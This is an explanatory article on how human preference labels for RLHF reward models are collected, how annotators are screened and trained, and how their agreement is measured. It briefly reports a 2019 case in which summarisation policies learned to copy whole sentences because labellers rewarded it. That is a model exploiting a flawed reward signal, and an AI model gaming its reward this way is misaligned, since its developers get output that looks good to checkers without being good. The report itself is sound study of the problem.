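# Trained and Untrained Annotators in Preference Labelling: Agreement and Reward-Model Data Quality

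## Preference comparisons, reward models and annotators

A preference label is an annotator's record of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, sometimes with a note of how much better. Developers of language models collect these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that people will use. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

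Annotators range from crowd workers who have read one page of instructions to contractors who practise the task and get feedback from the research team on their mistakes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting human preference data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. A typical contract runs for about six weeks. The first week is partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Language models now produce many preference labels far more cheaply, and academic studies get comparable results from them. According to Lambert, however, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms.

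### One comparison, from prompt to policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, the prompt is a post by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first ever date tomorrow and would like tips. He met the woman at a festival a few days ago, and they are going to cycle to the beach. Summary A, from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B, from a model trained on human feedback, mentions that this is a first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous, but leaves out how they met.

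When two summaries of a post, A and B, omit different things, an annotator must decide which omission matters more. The researchers' criterion was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to somebody who will never read it. If the annotator picks B on this basis, the resulting training pair consists of the post, the chosen summary B and the rejected summary A. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

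Some other projects show annotators four responses at once, which spreads the effort of reading a long prompt over more options. Others ask for the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, though reward-model training commonly uses only which response was preferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers hold conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those trying to provoke harmful behaviour chose the worse one, so anyone who missed that instruction would have produced reversed labels.

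To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarise and added a small final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until chosen summaries tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The policy then writes summaries of many posts, the reward model scores each whole summary, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score that counts includes a penalty:

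$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The penalty grows as the policy drifts towards text that the starting model would rarely write. This keeps the policy near the kind of summary used to train the reward model, whose scores for other text are unreliable. OpenAI reports that policy training ran for one million summaries. That is about fifteen machine scores for every human judgement behind them, and no human checks those scores individually.

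Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, but they depend just as much on the labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A rule must connect the scores to the choices. Nearly all projects use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves for rating sports teams. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning a comparison equals the response's share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$, then

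$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model, accordingly, as logistic regression on score differences.

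The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one labelled pair it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives summary B a score of 1.5 and summary A a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers B. If the annotator chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly each label moves the scores, and it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore moves the scores almost three times as strongly as one that agrees with it, whether the annotator noticed a real difference that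 the scores don't reflect or clicked on the wrong summary.

If ten annotators label the same pair and seven prefer B, the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability that B is preferred is 0.7, which puts B's score ahead of A's by $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85. Unanimous labels would push the scores much further apart. The fitted difference is the same whether the three who chose A had a defensible preference for it or were in a hurry.

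An extension of the model allows for annotators who differ in care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a rationality coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference. When the difference is 1, an annotator with a $\beta$ of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of zero picks at random. The usual loss sets $\beta$ to 1 for everyone. Estimating it properly requires calibration questions with known answers, which most labelling tasks lack, so in practice a careful contractor's label and a careless worker's label usually get the same weight in training.

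Preference labels differ from the answers in a mathematics dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these labels as judgements that people make under instructions, within a cultural context and under time pressure, and says that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

### How annotator quality became a concern

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarisation policies at OpenAI on 60,000 comparisons bought through the labelling firm Scale AI. The policies mostly learned to copy, and the one for news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time. The labellers preferred the machine's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers did not share this preference, and on the Reddit task they agreed with the labellers far less often than with one another.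 The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a worker who only checks for copied sentences can work fast. Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the limiting factor. They thought that adding labels to the training data continuously had made the problem worse, because a poor worker's choices could already be in use before anyone noticed. For the 2020 project OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, onboarded them, gave them regular feedback, and checked their choices against the researchers' own throughout. Labellers and researchers then agreed about as often as researchers agreed among themselves, and the summaries improved greatly. But the 2020 project also used much larger models, collected its labels in batches and changed parts of the algorithm, so it is unclear how much the work with the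 labellers contributed.

### Who labels, and what "trained" covers

Untrained crowd workers read the task page and start. Trained contractors have practised the task and received feedback on it, as OpenAI's did in 2020. Specialists have a degree, job or language that the prompts require. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, studies datasets from highly selected experts because crowd workers might not label such material satisfactorily. Researchers also label. They write the example comparisons and often supply the answers used to assess the other annotators. Ziegler and colleagues routinely checked their models with their own labels because they knew they would attempt the task honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results as evidence.

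The line between trained and untrained annotators is blurry. Bai and colleagues let their crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but also kept a chat channel where workers could raise hard cases. Even without feedback, annotators learn something as they grow familiar with a repeated task, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that fatigue and boredom work against this.

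Whether the researchers' own choices should be the standard depends on the project's purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between projects in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for and projects in which annotators supply independent evidence or represent the public. Correcting annotators until they match the researchers makes sense for the first purpose, but it would distort the data if the project needed a sample of public opinion.

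"Trained annotators" can refer to four practices. Screening means choosing annotators by a test or by their past work, without teaching them anything. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 effort to make its language model follow instructions, for which the company tested applicants and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff. Instruction with feedback changes how a given person labels. Subject expertise is knowledge that annotators bring from outside the task. A pharmacist can tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is wrong, but may not know whether the project prefers short or thorough answers. Filtering happens after collection, when the project removes labels, items or annotators, often because they disagree with the rest.

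Most pipelines mix these. In the 2019 project, Scale AI taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It hid those comparisons in its freelancers' work as test questions, stopped using freelancers who did badly, and threw away data from low-quality workers. The freelancers also had written instructions and some example comparisons by the researchers to learn from. Saying only that the data came from "trained annotators" would be accurate but would leave out these details.

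An invented example shows why the difference matters. Ten workers each label the same 100 comparisons, 60 easy and 40 hard, which the researchers have also labelled. Six careful workers each match the researchers on 54 of the easy comparisons and 26 of the hard ones. Four hurried workers each match them on 39 easy and 21 hard ones, so they do little better than chance on the hard comparisons. Across all 1,000 labels, the workers agree with the researchers 72% of the time. The researchers want 80% agreement and can reach it in three ways.

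| What the project does | Labels it keeps | Agreement with researchers | Agreement on hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 72% | 60% |
| Gives the four hurried workers feedback until they label as well as the other six, and has them label again | 1,000 | 80% | 65% |
| Dismisses the four and deletes their labels | 600 | 80% | 65% |
| Deletes the forty hard comparisons | 600 | 80% | No labels left |

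Only the feedback improved the workers' labelling. Dismissing four workers leaves the other six as good as before, and if the project replaces the four from the same pool without a test, it should expect agreement with the researchers to return to about 72%. Deleting the hard comparisons does not improve anyone's labelling, and the ten workers will again match the researchers 60% of the time when new hard ones arrive. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the workers and the comparisons stayed the same between the two measurements.

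The reward model also receives different data in each case. The last two rows have the same number of labels and the same rate of agreement, but the last row contains no close calls. Close calls are common in this kind of work. Ziegler and colleagues point out that pairs of similar outputs play a large part in training, because both responses usually come from the same policy. A reward model trained only on the sixty easy comparisons would have to score such pairs without having learned from any.

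## How platform workers are recruited, instructed and trained

The ten workers in that example were already on the job, but a real project has to find its workers, decide how much to explain to them, and decide what to do when their choices differ from the researchers'. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA have published accounts of how they did this, and they differ widely in how much they taught their workers.

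### OpenAI's summarisation project, step by step

Before writing instructions for their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. For a related task, in which labellers scored single summaries, they also ran a trial with a small group. They then added a section answering that group's common questions to the instructions for all later labellers.

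The researchers listed six qualities of a good summary in the instructions for comparisons: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They asked labellers to give more weight to the qualities at the top of the list, but set no fixed rule for trading one against another. Labellers would "pick up" the skill of weighing them "through practice and feedback".

OpenAI recruited new labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. All of them first went through a paid training round on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labellers who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers, but did not publish either figure. Because the round both trained and screened labellers, the effects of training and screening on the later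 agreement of those who stayed cannot be separated.

In the main work, labellers read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which the researchers called a naive interpretation. For example, the human-written summary of the post about the date at the beach begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who reads only this would probably conclude that a long relationship has just ended, but the writer says that he has never been on a date, although he had a girlfriend for three years. A labeller who had read the post first would know what the summary was meant to convey and could easily miss that it is misleading.

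After this step, the labeller read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that A is better to confident that B is. Because people use such scales differently, the researchers worked out, for each labeller, the confidence level above which that person's choices should match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. They chose between candidate reward models by testing them only on labels above that level.

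Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a pool that several people labelled. The researchers used this pool as a rough measure of quality and showed labellers the cases on which they had disagreed. From time to time they also labelled comparisons themselves and checked each labeller's choices against their own. Labellers could ask questions and argue about difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally made video calls to individual labellers to discuss disagreements. They kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

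Long projects also risk what the researchers called labeller drift, a slow change in the standard the group applies as new people join and experienced people develop habits. To detect this, the researchers included in most batches comparisons between a summary from one unchanging model and the summary written by the post's author. Neither source changed, so a change in how often workers preferred the model's summary would have come from the workers. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against a general shift in taste, though the check could miss two groups of workers drifting in opposite directions.

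### Screening for InstructGPT

Summaries of Reddit posts rarely require a judgement about harm. The customers whose prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT could ask for anything, and some of their prompts were violent, sexual or political. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore put more effort into choosing people before the work began. They tested candidates in four ways:

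- Candidates marked which texts in a set were sensitive, and the researchers compared the answers with their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers scored each response from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

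The 75% soft cutoff applied to both the marking and the ranking, and candidates also needed an average of about 6 out of 7 for their writing. Nobody could check the answers to the last question, so the final choice was subjective. OpenAI asked that question because it could not legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that could collectively recognise offence in many areas. The researchers selected candidates using anonymised data.

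OpenAI hired a team of about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select them. The contractors went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a chat room. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. This group supplied no training data and served only to check whether other people shared the team's preferences. Its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened team did. The screening test, which OpenAI designed mainly to find people who notice harmful text, therefore probably does not explain the team's consistency.

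During the project, Ouyang and colleagues rewrote confusing passages in the instructions, changed the list of questions about each response, and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Labels from the beginning and the end therefore follow somewhat different rules.

OpenAI deliberately asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training a model to refuse some requests would have required decisions that they left for later. How much a model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

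### One comparison under two sets of instructions

An invented example illustrates how this difference affects a label. A shopkeeper asks for a short advertisement saying that her hand cream cures eczema. Response A is lively and includes the claim. Response B is just as lively, but it calls the cream soothing for dry skin and explains in one line why it leaves out the claim.

An annotator who puts helpfulness first should choose A, which does what the user asked. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to prefer the more truthful and harmless response in most cases. They could choose the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, it was at most slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. Response A fails at least the second condition, because a false cure is a serious untruth, so an annotator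 following these instructions should choose B.

If the shopkeeper instead asks for the words "the best-loved hand cream in town", the untruth is minor and nothing important depends on it. An annotator who finds A much more helpful should then choose it under both sets of instructions. OpenAI did not define "much more helpful", but suggested that in borderline cases annotators ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

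In the eczema case, two careful annotators with different instructions would produce opposite labels without either making a mistake. A reward model trained on the first label would learn to score the false claim higher, and one trained on the second would learn to score it lower. Someone comparing the labels without knowing the instructions would count a disagreement and might blame one annotator for carelessness.

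Projects often have to narrow a broad question. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They instead asked more specific questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice, contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Stiennon and colleagues also changed their instructions when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They asked labellers to care less about fluent sentences, because the articles' reference summaries had originally been bullet points. They also asked them to care less about whether a summary matched the intent of the original, which had been important for Reddit posts.

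*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) is a collection of comparisons for testing reward models that handle both images and text. Its annotators agreed more when they were instructed to consider only major errors and omissions. This is reasonable for a test set, which needs clear answers, but less obviously right for training data. The resulting labels contain no information about small faults, which are the only difference between the responses in many pairs from a strong model.

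### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic selected workers for its helpful-and-harmless data by their conversations with a model rather than by their labels. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model would also be good judges of its replies. They invited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and let them begin. They then read sample dialogues from the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also added workers from Upwork after similar light checks, and banned a few people whose data was very poor.

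The researchers were in daily contact with a group of about 30 "select" workers. A larger group from MTurk worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers never chose workers by how often they agreed with anyone. They hoped a large and varied dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller one with stricter checks. When they measured agreement afterwards, their workers matched the researchers much less often than OpenAI's labellers had.

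Workers were largely free to decide what "helpful" meant, but the helpfulness task linked to a page of advanced instructions with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. A reply that names an exact fare is "a terrible response", because the model cannot know it. A reply that explains this limit and then offers a rough estimate is better than one that only explains the limit. Anthropic asked workers to check factual claims and to regard every web link in a reply with suspicion, but workers often preferred replies with broken links. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and they describe no practice round in which workers would have learned that they had rewarded a false link.

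There is some evidence against the guess about good writers. Anthropic had workers review one another's conversations and rate each choice between replies, then considered using their performance as reviewers to estimate how good they were at writing conversations. But the workers who reviewed well were often not the ones whose conversations the researchers admired. The review scores were noisy, so this doesn't settle the matter, but the selection probably improved the prompts, which the workers wrote themselves, more than the labels.

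### Benchmark items

The usual way to check labels directly is to mix comparisons with known answers, called benchmark or golden items, into every worker's tasks. The researchers carefully label a small set of these comparisons, don't tell workers which ones they are, and count how often each worker gives the expected answer. Workers who know that such items exist have a reason to label every comparison as the researchers would.

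A longer entrance test separates good workers from weak ones more reliably. If a project requires at least 15 matches on 20 benchmark items, a worker who would match the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about an 80% chance of passing. A worker who would match them only 65% of the time still passes about a quarter of the time. If the project requires at least 75 matches on 100 items, the chances are about 91% and 2%. A short entrance test therefore admits a fair number of weak workers and rejects some good ones, so projects need to keep testing during the work. In OpenAI's 2020 project, each contractor made about 800 comparisons on average. The shared pool would have supplied between 80 and 160 of them, which is enough for a useful estimate of most individuals.

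The choice of test items can also mislead. Researchers tend to choose clear cases because they want benchmark answers that nobody can reasonably dispute. For example, Scale AI's hidden test questions for OpenAI in 2019 were comparisons on which several trusted labellers had agreed. A worker who does well on clear cases but guesses on close ones would pass such a test.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that screening workers by agreement did not suit their task. Their workers had open conversations, so each judged replies to prompts that nobody else had seen. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies is harder in a sophisticated conversation. Dismissing people with low scores would have removed some of the best writers. The researchers also replaced their models often during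 the project, so the quality of the replies kept changing. They instead relied on reading samples of the conversations.

### Pay by the hour and by the task

Workers on MTurk earn a fixed sum for each task, while those on Upwork can work for an hourly wage. At 40 cents a comparison, a worker who takes two minutes over each one earns 12 dollars an hour, and a worker who takes thirty seconds earns 48. Paying by the task therefore rewards speed, and only quality checks discourage rushing. Workers on an hourly wage have no such incentive to work quickly, which may be why OpenAI, which paid by the hour, also set a minimum speed.

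Anthropic's select workers came from MTurk and Upwork in roughly equal numbers, but the MTurk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. On average, each MTurk worker produced four to six times as many as an Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to MTurk's pay, which encouraged quicker conversations, and partly to MTurk workers choosing to take on more work. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from Upwork workers, who were paid by the hour. This was their impression, and they did not compare label quality between the two groups.

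Pay per task also needs regular adjustment. Some of Anthropic's models generated many replies and showed only the best ones, so workers had to wait. When workers reported that these conversations took longer, the researchers raised the rate. They also paid bonuses to MTurk workers who lost time to technical faults, and tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

### Training run by vendors

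OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with their workers directly. Many buyers instead use a labelling firm, which recruits and trains the annotators and checks their work before delivery. Some buyers then recheck a sample of each batch and return the whole batch if too few labels match their own. NVIDIA has described this arrangement for three successive datasets.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 annotators in the United States, recruited by Scale AI. Candidates first completed preliminary assignments, including English tests. Those who qualified took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. NVIDIA supplied guidelines that defined every quality to be rated and every point on the scale, with annotated examples. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation, software ran further checks, and NVIDIA then did its own review. The course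 and test would make these people trained annotators, although NVIDIA did not publish the pass mark or say how many failed.

The annotators rated one response at a time for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4, so strictly speaking they did not produce preference labels. NVIDIA preferred this method because the number of judgements grows more slowly as responses are added. Four responses to a prompt need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons, and eight responses need eight ratings but twenty-eight comparisons.

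For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) engaged about 1,000 annotators and had at least three rate each response, where the earlier project had used one. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to give the better one a suitably higher score. The early ratings agreed poorly, and NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how to apply the guidelines in unclear cases, such as whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Agreement rose considerably, but over the same period Scale AI removed the work of annotators it no longer trusted, and NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better instruction.

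These annotators were fluent English speakers without expertise in programming, so NVIDIA removed prompts in other languages and prompts that contained code. For the third dataset it kept such prompts and looked for people who could judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, in four pools:

| Pool | Vendor | Entry requirement beyond the general one | Largest groups by location |
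|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | Translated | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

NVIDIA adapted the instructions to each pool. It asked the programmers to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. It asked the multilingual annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language. For example, if a user writes in Chinese, the annotator takes two points off the coherence rating for an answer in English and four for an answer in Japanese. The penalty for English is smaller because users probably know some English. Without such a rule, some annotators might ignore the wrong language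 in an otherwise excellent answer, and others might reject the answer outright.

The third dataset does contain preference labels. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale with no tie option, though they could declare both responses invalid. Each person wrote one or two sentences explaining their choice and a longer justification for each response's helpfulness rating. Written reasons make it harder to rush and give reviewers something to check. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models, and both vendors took measures to prevent such use.

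The degree and job requirements do not teach annotators the project's own priorities, such as how much a missing comment in the code should count. The size of the workforce matters here because a larger one leaves each annotator fewer comparisons to learn from. NVIDIA's published dataset keeps three judgements for each of about 40,500 comparisons, or about 19 judgements per annotator, against some 800 comparisons per contractor in OpenAI's 2020 project. NVIDIA's figure would be higher if it included the judgements the company discarded, and some annotators certainly did far more than others. Still, a person who makes twenty or thirty comparisons has little time to benefit from feedback, so such a project depends more heavily on its entry requirements, written guidelines and later checks.

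### What developers disclose

Developers of the largest models have published much less than this. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had disclosed little about the preference data for its Llama models beyond its size, with more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 and ten million samples for Llama 3, a figure that included other training data. In 2025 Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, and took this as a sign that the companies still found such data valuable. The jobs were advertised publicly, but a job advertisement does not show how a company trains the people it hires or how often it discards their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions preference selection only briefly, without details of how the workers were selected or corrected.

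NVIDIA's 2025 account is far more detailed, covering the vendors, the number of annotators, their locations, the entry requirements and the guidelines. It gives only principles for pay. Scale AI sets rates according to the project, the expertise it needs and the local cost of living, and Translated ensures that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. The description of the data collection lists degrees, work experience and fluency but does not mention a training course like the one in 2023, so it is unclear whether the specialists had practised the labelling task before they started.

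Sometimes even the buyer does not know how the annotators were trained. In the three pools that Scale AI managed, annotators usually judged one response to be clearly better. In Translated's multilingual pool, weak preferences and ties were the most common result after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggested that Scale AI might have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggested that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, were easier, so the responses differed less. But the code prompts came from the same collection, and the programmers whom Scale AI managed still gave strong judgements.

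## How agreement is measured

Projects usually judge training by whether annotators agree more afterwards, but agreement can refer to four different comparisons. Inter-annotator agreement within a group compares its members with one another, for example one crowd worker with another. Agreement between groups compares, for example, crowd workers with trained contractors. Researcher agreement compares annotators with the people who wrote the instructions. Self-agreement compares an annotator's choice with their own earlier choice on the same pair of responses.

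A high figure for one of these does not guarantee a high figure for another. If every worker in a group picks the longer response, they will agree with one another and with themselves almost perfectly, but they will match the researchers only when the researchers also prefer the longer one. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Content analysis has older terms for these distinctions, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from Klaus Krippendorff. Stability is a person's consistency over time, reproducibility is consistency between people, and accuracy is closeness to a given standard.

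Average agreement within a group can hide which annotators disagree. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators marked whether texts contained stigma, with an exact agreement of 62%. In the next round, a newcomer joined two returning annotators, and exact agreement fell to 39%. Comparing each pair separately showed that most of the fall was due to the newcomer, who found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer was applying a much looser definition, the kind of difference that practice with feedback should reduce.

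### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number that both labelled. With more than two annotators, it is the share of matching pairs among all pairs of labels on the same comparison. Suppose two annotators each label 100 comparisons between responses A and B:

| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B | Total |
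|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| First annotator picks B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 72 of the 100. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50, so the 72 overstates how much the annotators have in common. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}, \qquad E = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

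Here $A$ is percentage agreement written as a fraction, $E$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of comparisons in which the first and second annotator choose option $k$. In the example, $E = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so $\kappa = 0.22/0.5 = 0.44$. Whenever two options are balanced, the formula reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{A - 0.5}{0.5} = 2A - 1$$

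Chance agreement is 50% if at least one of the two annotators picks each option equally often. If the first picks A half the time and the second picks it with any frequency $q$, chance agreement is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$. Real data come close to this. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators picked the same winner in 72.1% of cases. Assuming 50% chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.442. The published value is 0.421 because one option was somewhat more popular, which raised chance agreement to about 52%.

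Annotators agree by chance more often when they have fewer options, so the same percentage agreement can mean different things. Artstein and Poesio show that random annotators agree half the time on two equally likely categories, but only a third of the time on three. When two annotators each pick the best of four responses, chance agreement is 25%, so 46% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.46 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28$. With only two responses, 46% agreement gives a kappa of $2 \times 0.46 - 1 = -0.08$, slightly worse than chance. Annotators choosing between two responses would have to agree 64% of the time to match the four-way kappa.

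When two annotators pick different winners in a four-way choice, their choices contradict each other on only one pair. If one picks response 1 and the other picks response 2, they disagree about which of those two is better, but both prefer their own favourite to responses 3 and 4.

### Lopsided choices and Gwet's AC1

Kappa also depends on how often annotators use each option. Suppose two annotators compare an old model's responses with a new model's, and the new model is usually better:

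| | Second annotator prefers old model | Second annotator prefers new model |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers old model | 4 | 8 |
| First annotator prefers new model | 8 | 80 |

Suppose two annotators compare a new model's responses with another model's and agree on 84 of 100 comparisons. Each prefers the new model 88% of the time, so chance agreement is $0.12^2 + 0.88^2 = 0.79$, and kappa is only 0.24. If the responses were shown in random order and the same choices were recorded as "left" and "right", percentage agreement would still be 84%, but the options would be balanced and kappa would rise to 0.68. Papers that report kappa for preference labels should therefore say how the choices were recorded. The 0.68 measures agreement beyond what annotators could reach without reading the responses, while the 0.24 measures agreement beyond what they could reach by knowing that the new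 model is usually better. The lower figure therefore depends mostly on whether they agree about the exceptions.

Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all labels are the same. For example, *PairPref*, a 2026 benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, reports that two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Kappa was −0.010 because the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%.

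AC1, a coefficient proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, avoids this. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as though annotators had made all their choices at random, when at most a small part of the data could have arisen that way. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement, $E$. With two options, $E$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of labels that go to one of them. It is highest, at 0.5, when the options are balanced, in which case AC1 equals kappa, and it falls as one option becomes more common. For the old and new models, $E$ is $2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88 = 0.21$, and AC1 is 0.80.

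In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators also judged whether a response was complete, and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which implies about 88% agreement. The figures also imply that when one annotator said yes, another agreed only about half the time. A project could rely on these labels for the typical answer, but not for finding the complete responses. It is best to publish the percentage agreement, both coefficients and the share of labels each option received.

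### Ordered scales and ties

Many projects ask for the strength of a preference. Suppose two annotators label ten comparisons on a six-point scale without a tie, from −3 (A is much better) through −1 (A is slightly better) and 1 (B is slightly better) to 3 (B is much better):

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
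| Second annotator | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

They choose exactly the same point only twice, but they prefer the same response eight times. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives partial credit for labels that are close together. It compares the average squared distance between the two labels for the same comparison with the average squared distance between all possible pairings of the first annotator's labels and the second's:

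$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (x_i - y_j)^2$$

The squared distances in the table add up to 14, so $D_o$ is 1.4. $D_e$ is 7.6, and weighted kappa is $1 - 1.4/7.6 = 0.82$.

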